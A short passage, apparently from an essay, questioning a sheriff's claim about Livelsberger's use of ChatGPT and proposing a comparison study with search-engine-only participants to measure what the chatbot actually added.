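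The sheriff's claim has the same gap, because he showed that Livelsberger used ChatGPT but not that Livelsberger needed it. A soldier with Special Forces training might have managed with a search engine or what he already knew, and at the time of the announcement investigators hadn't established what set off the explosion. To find out what the chatbot added, someone would have to give people with a similar background the same harmless-looking questions and only a search engine, then compare their answers and the time they took with the record of his conversations.
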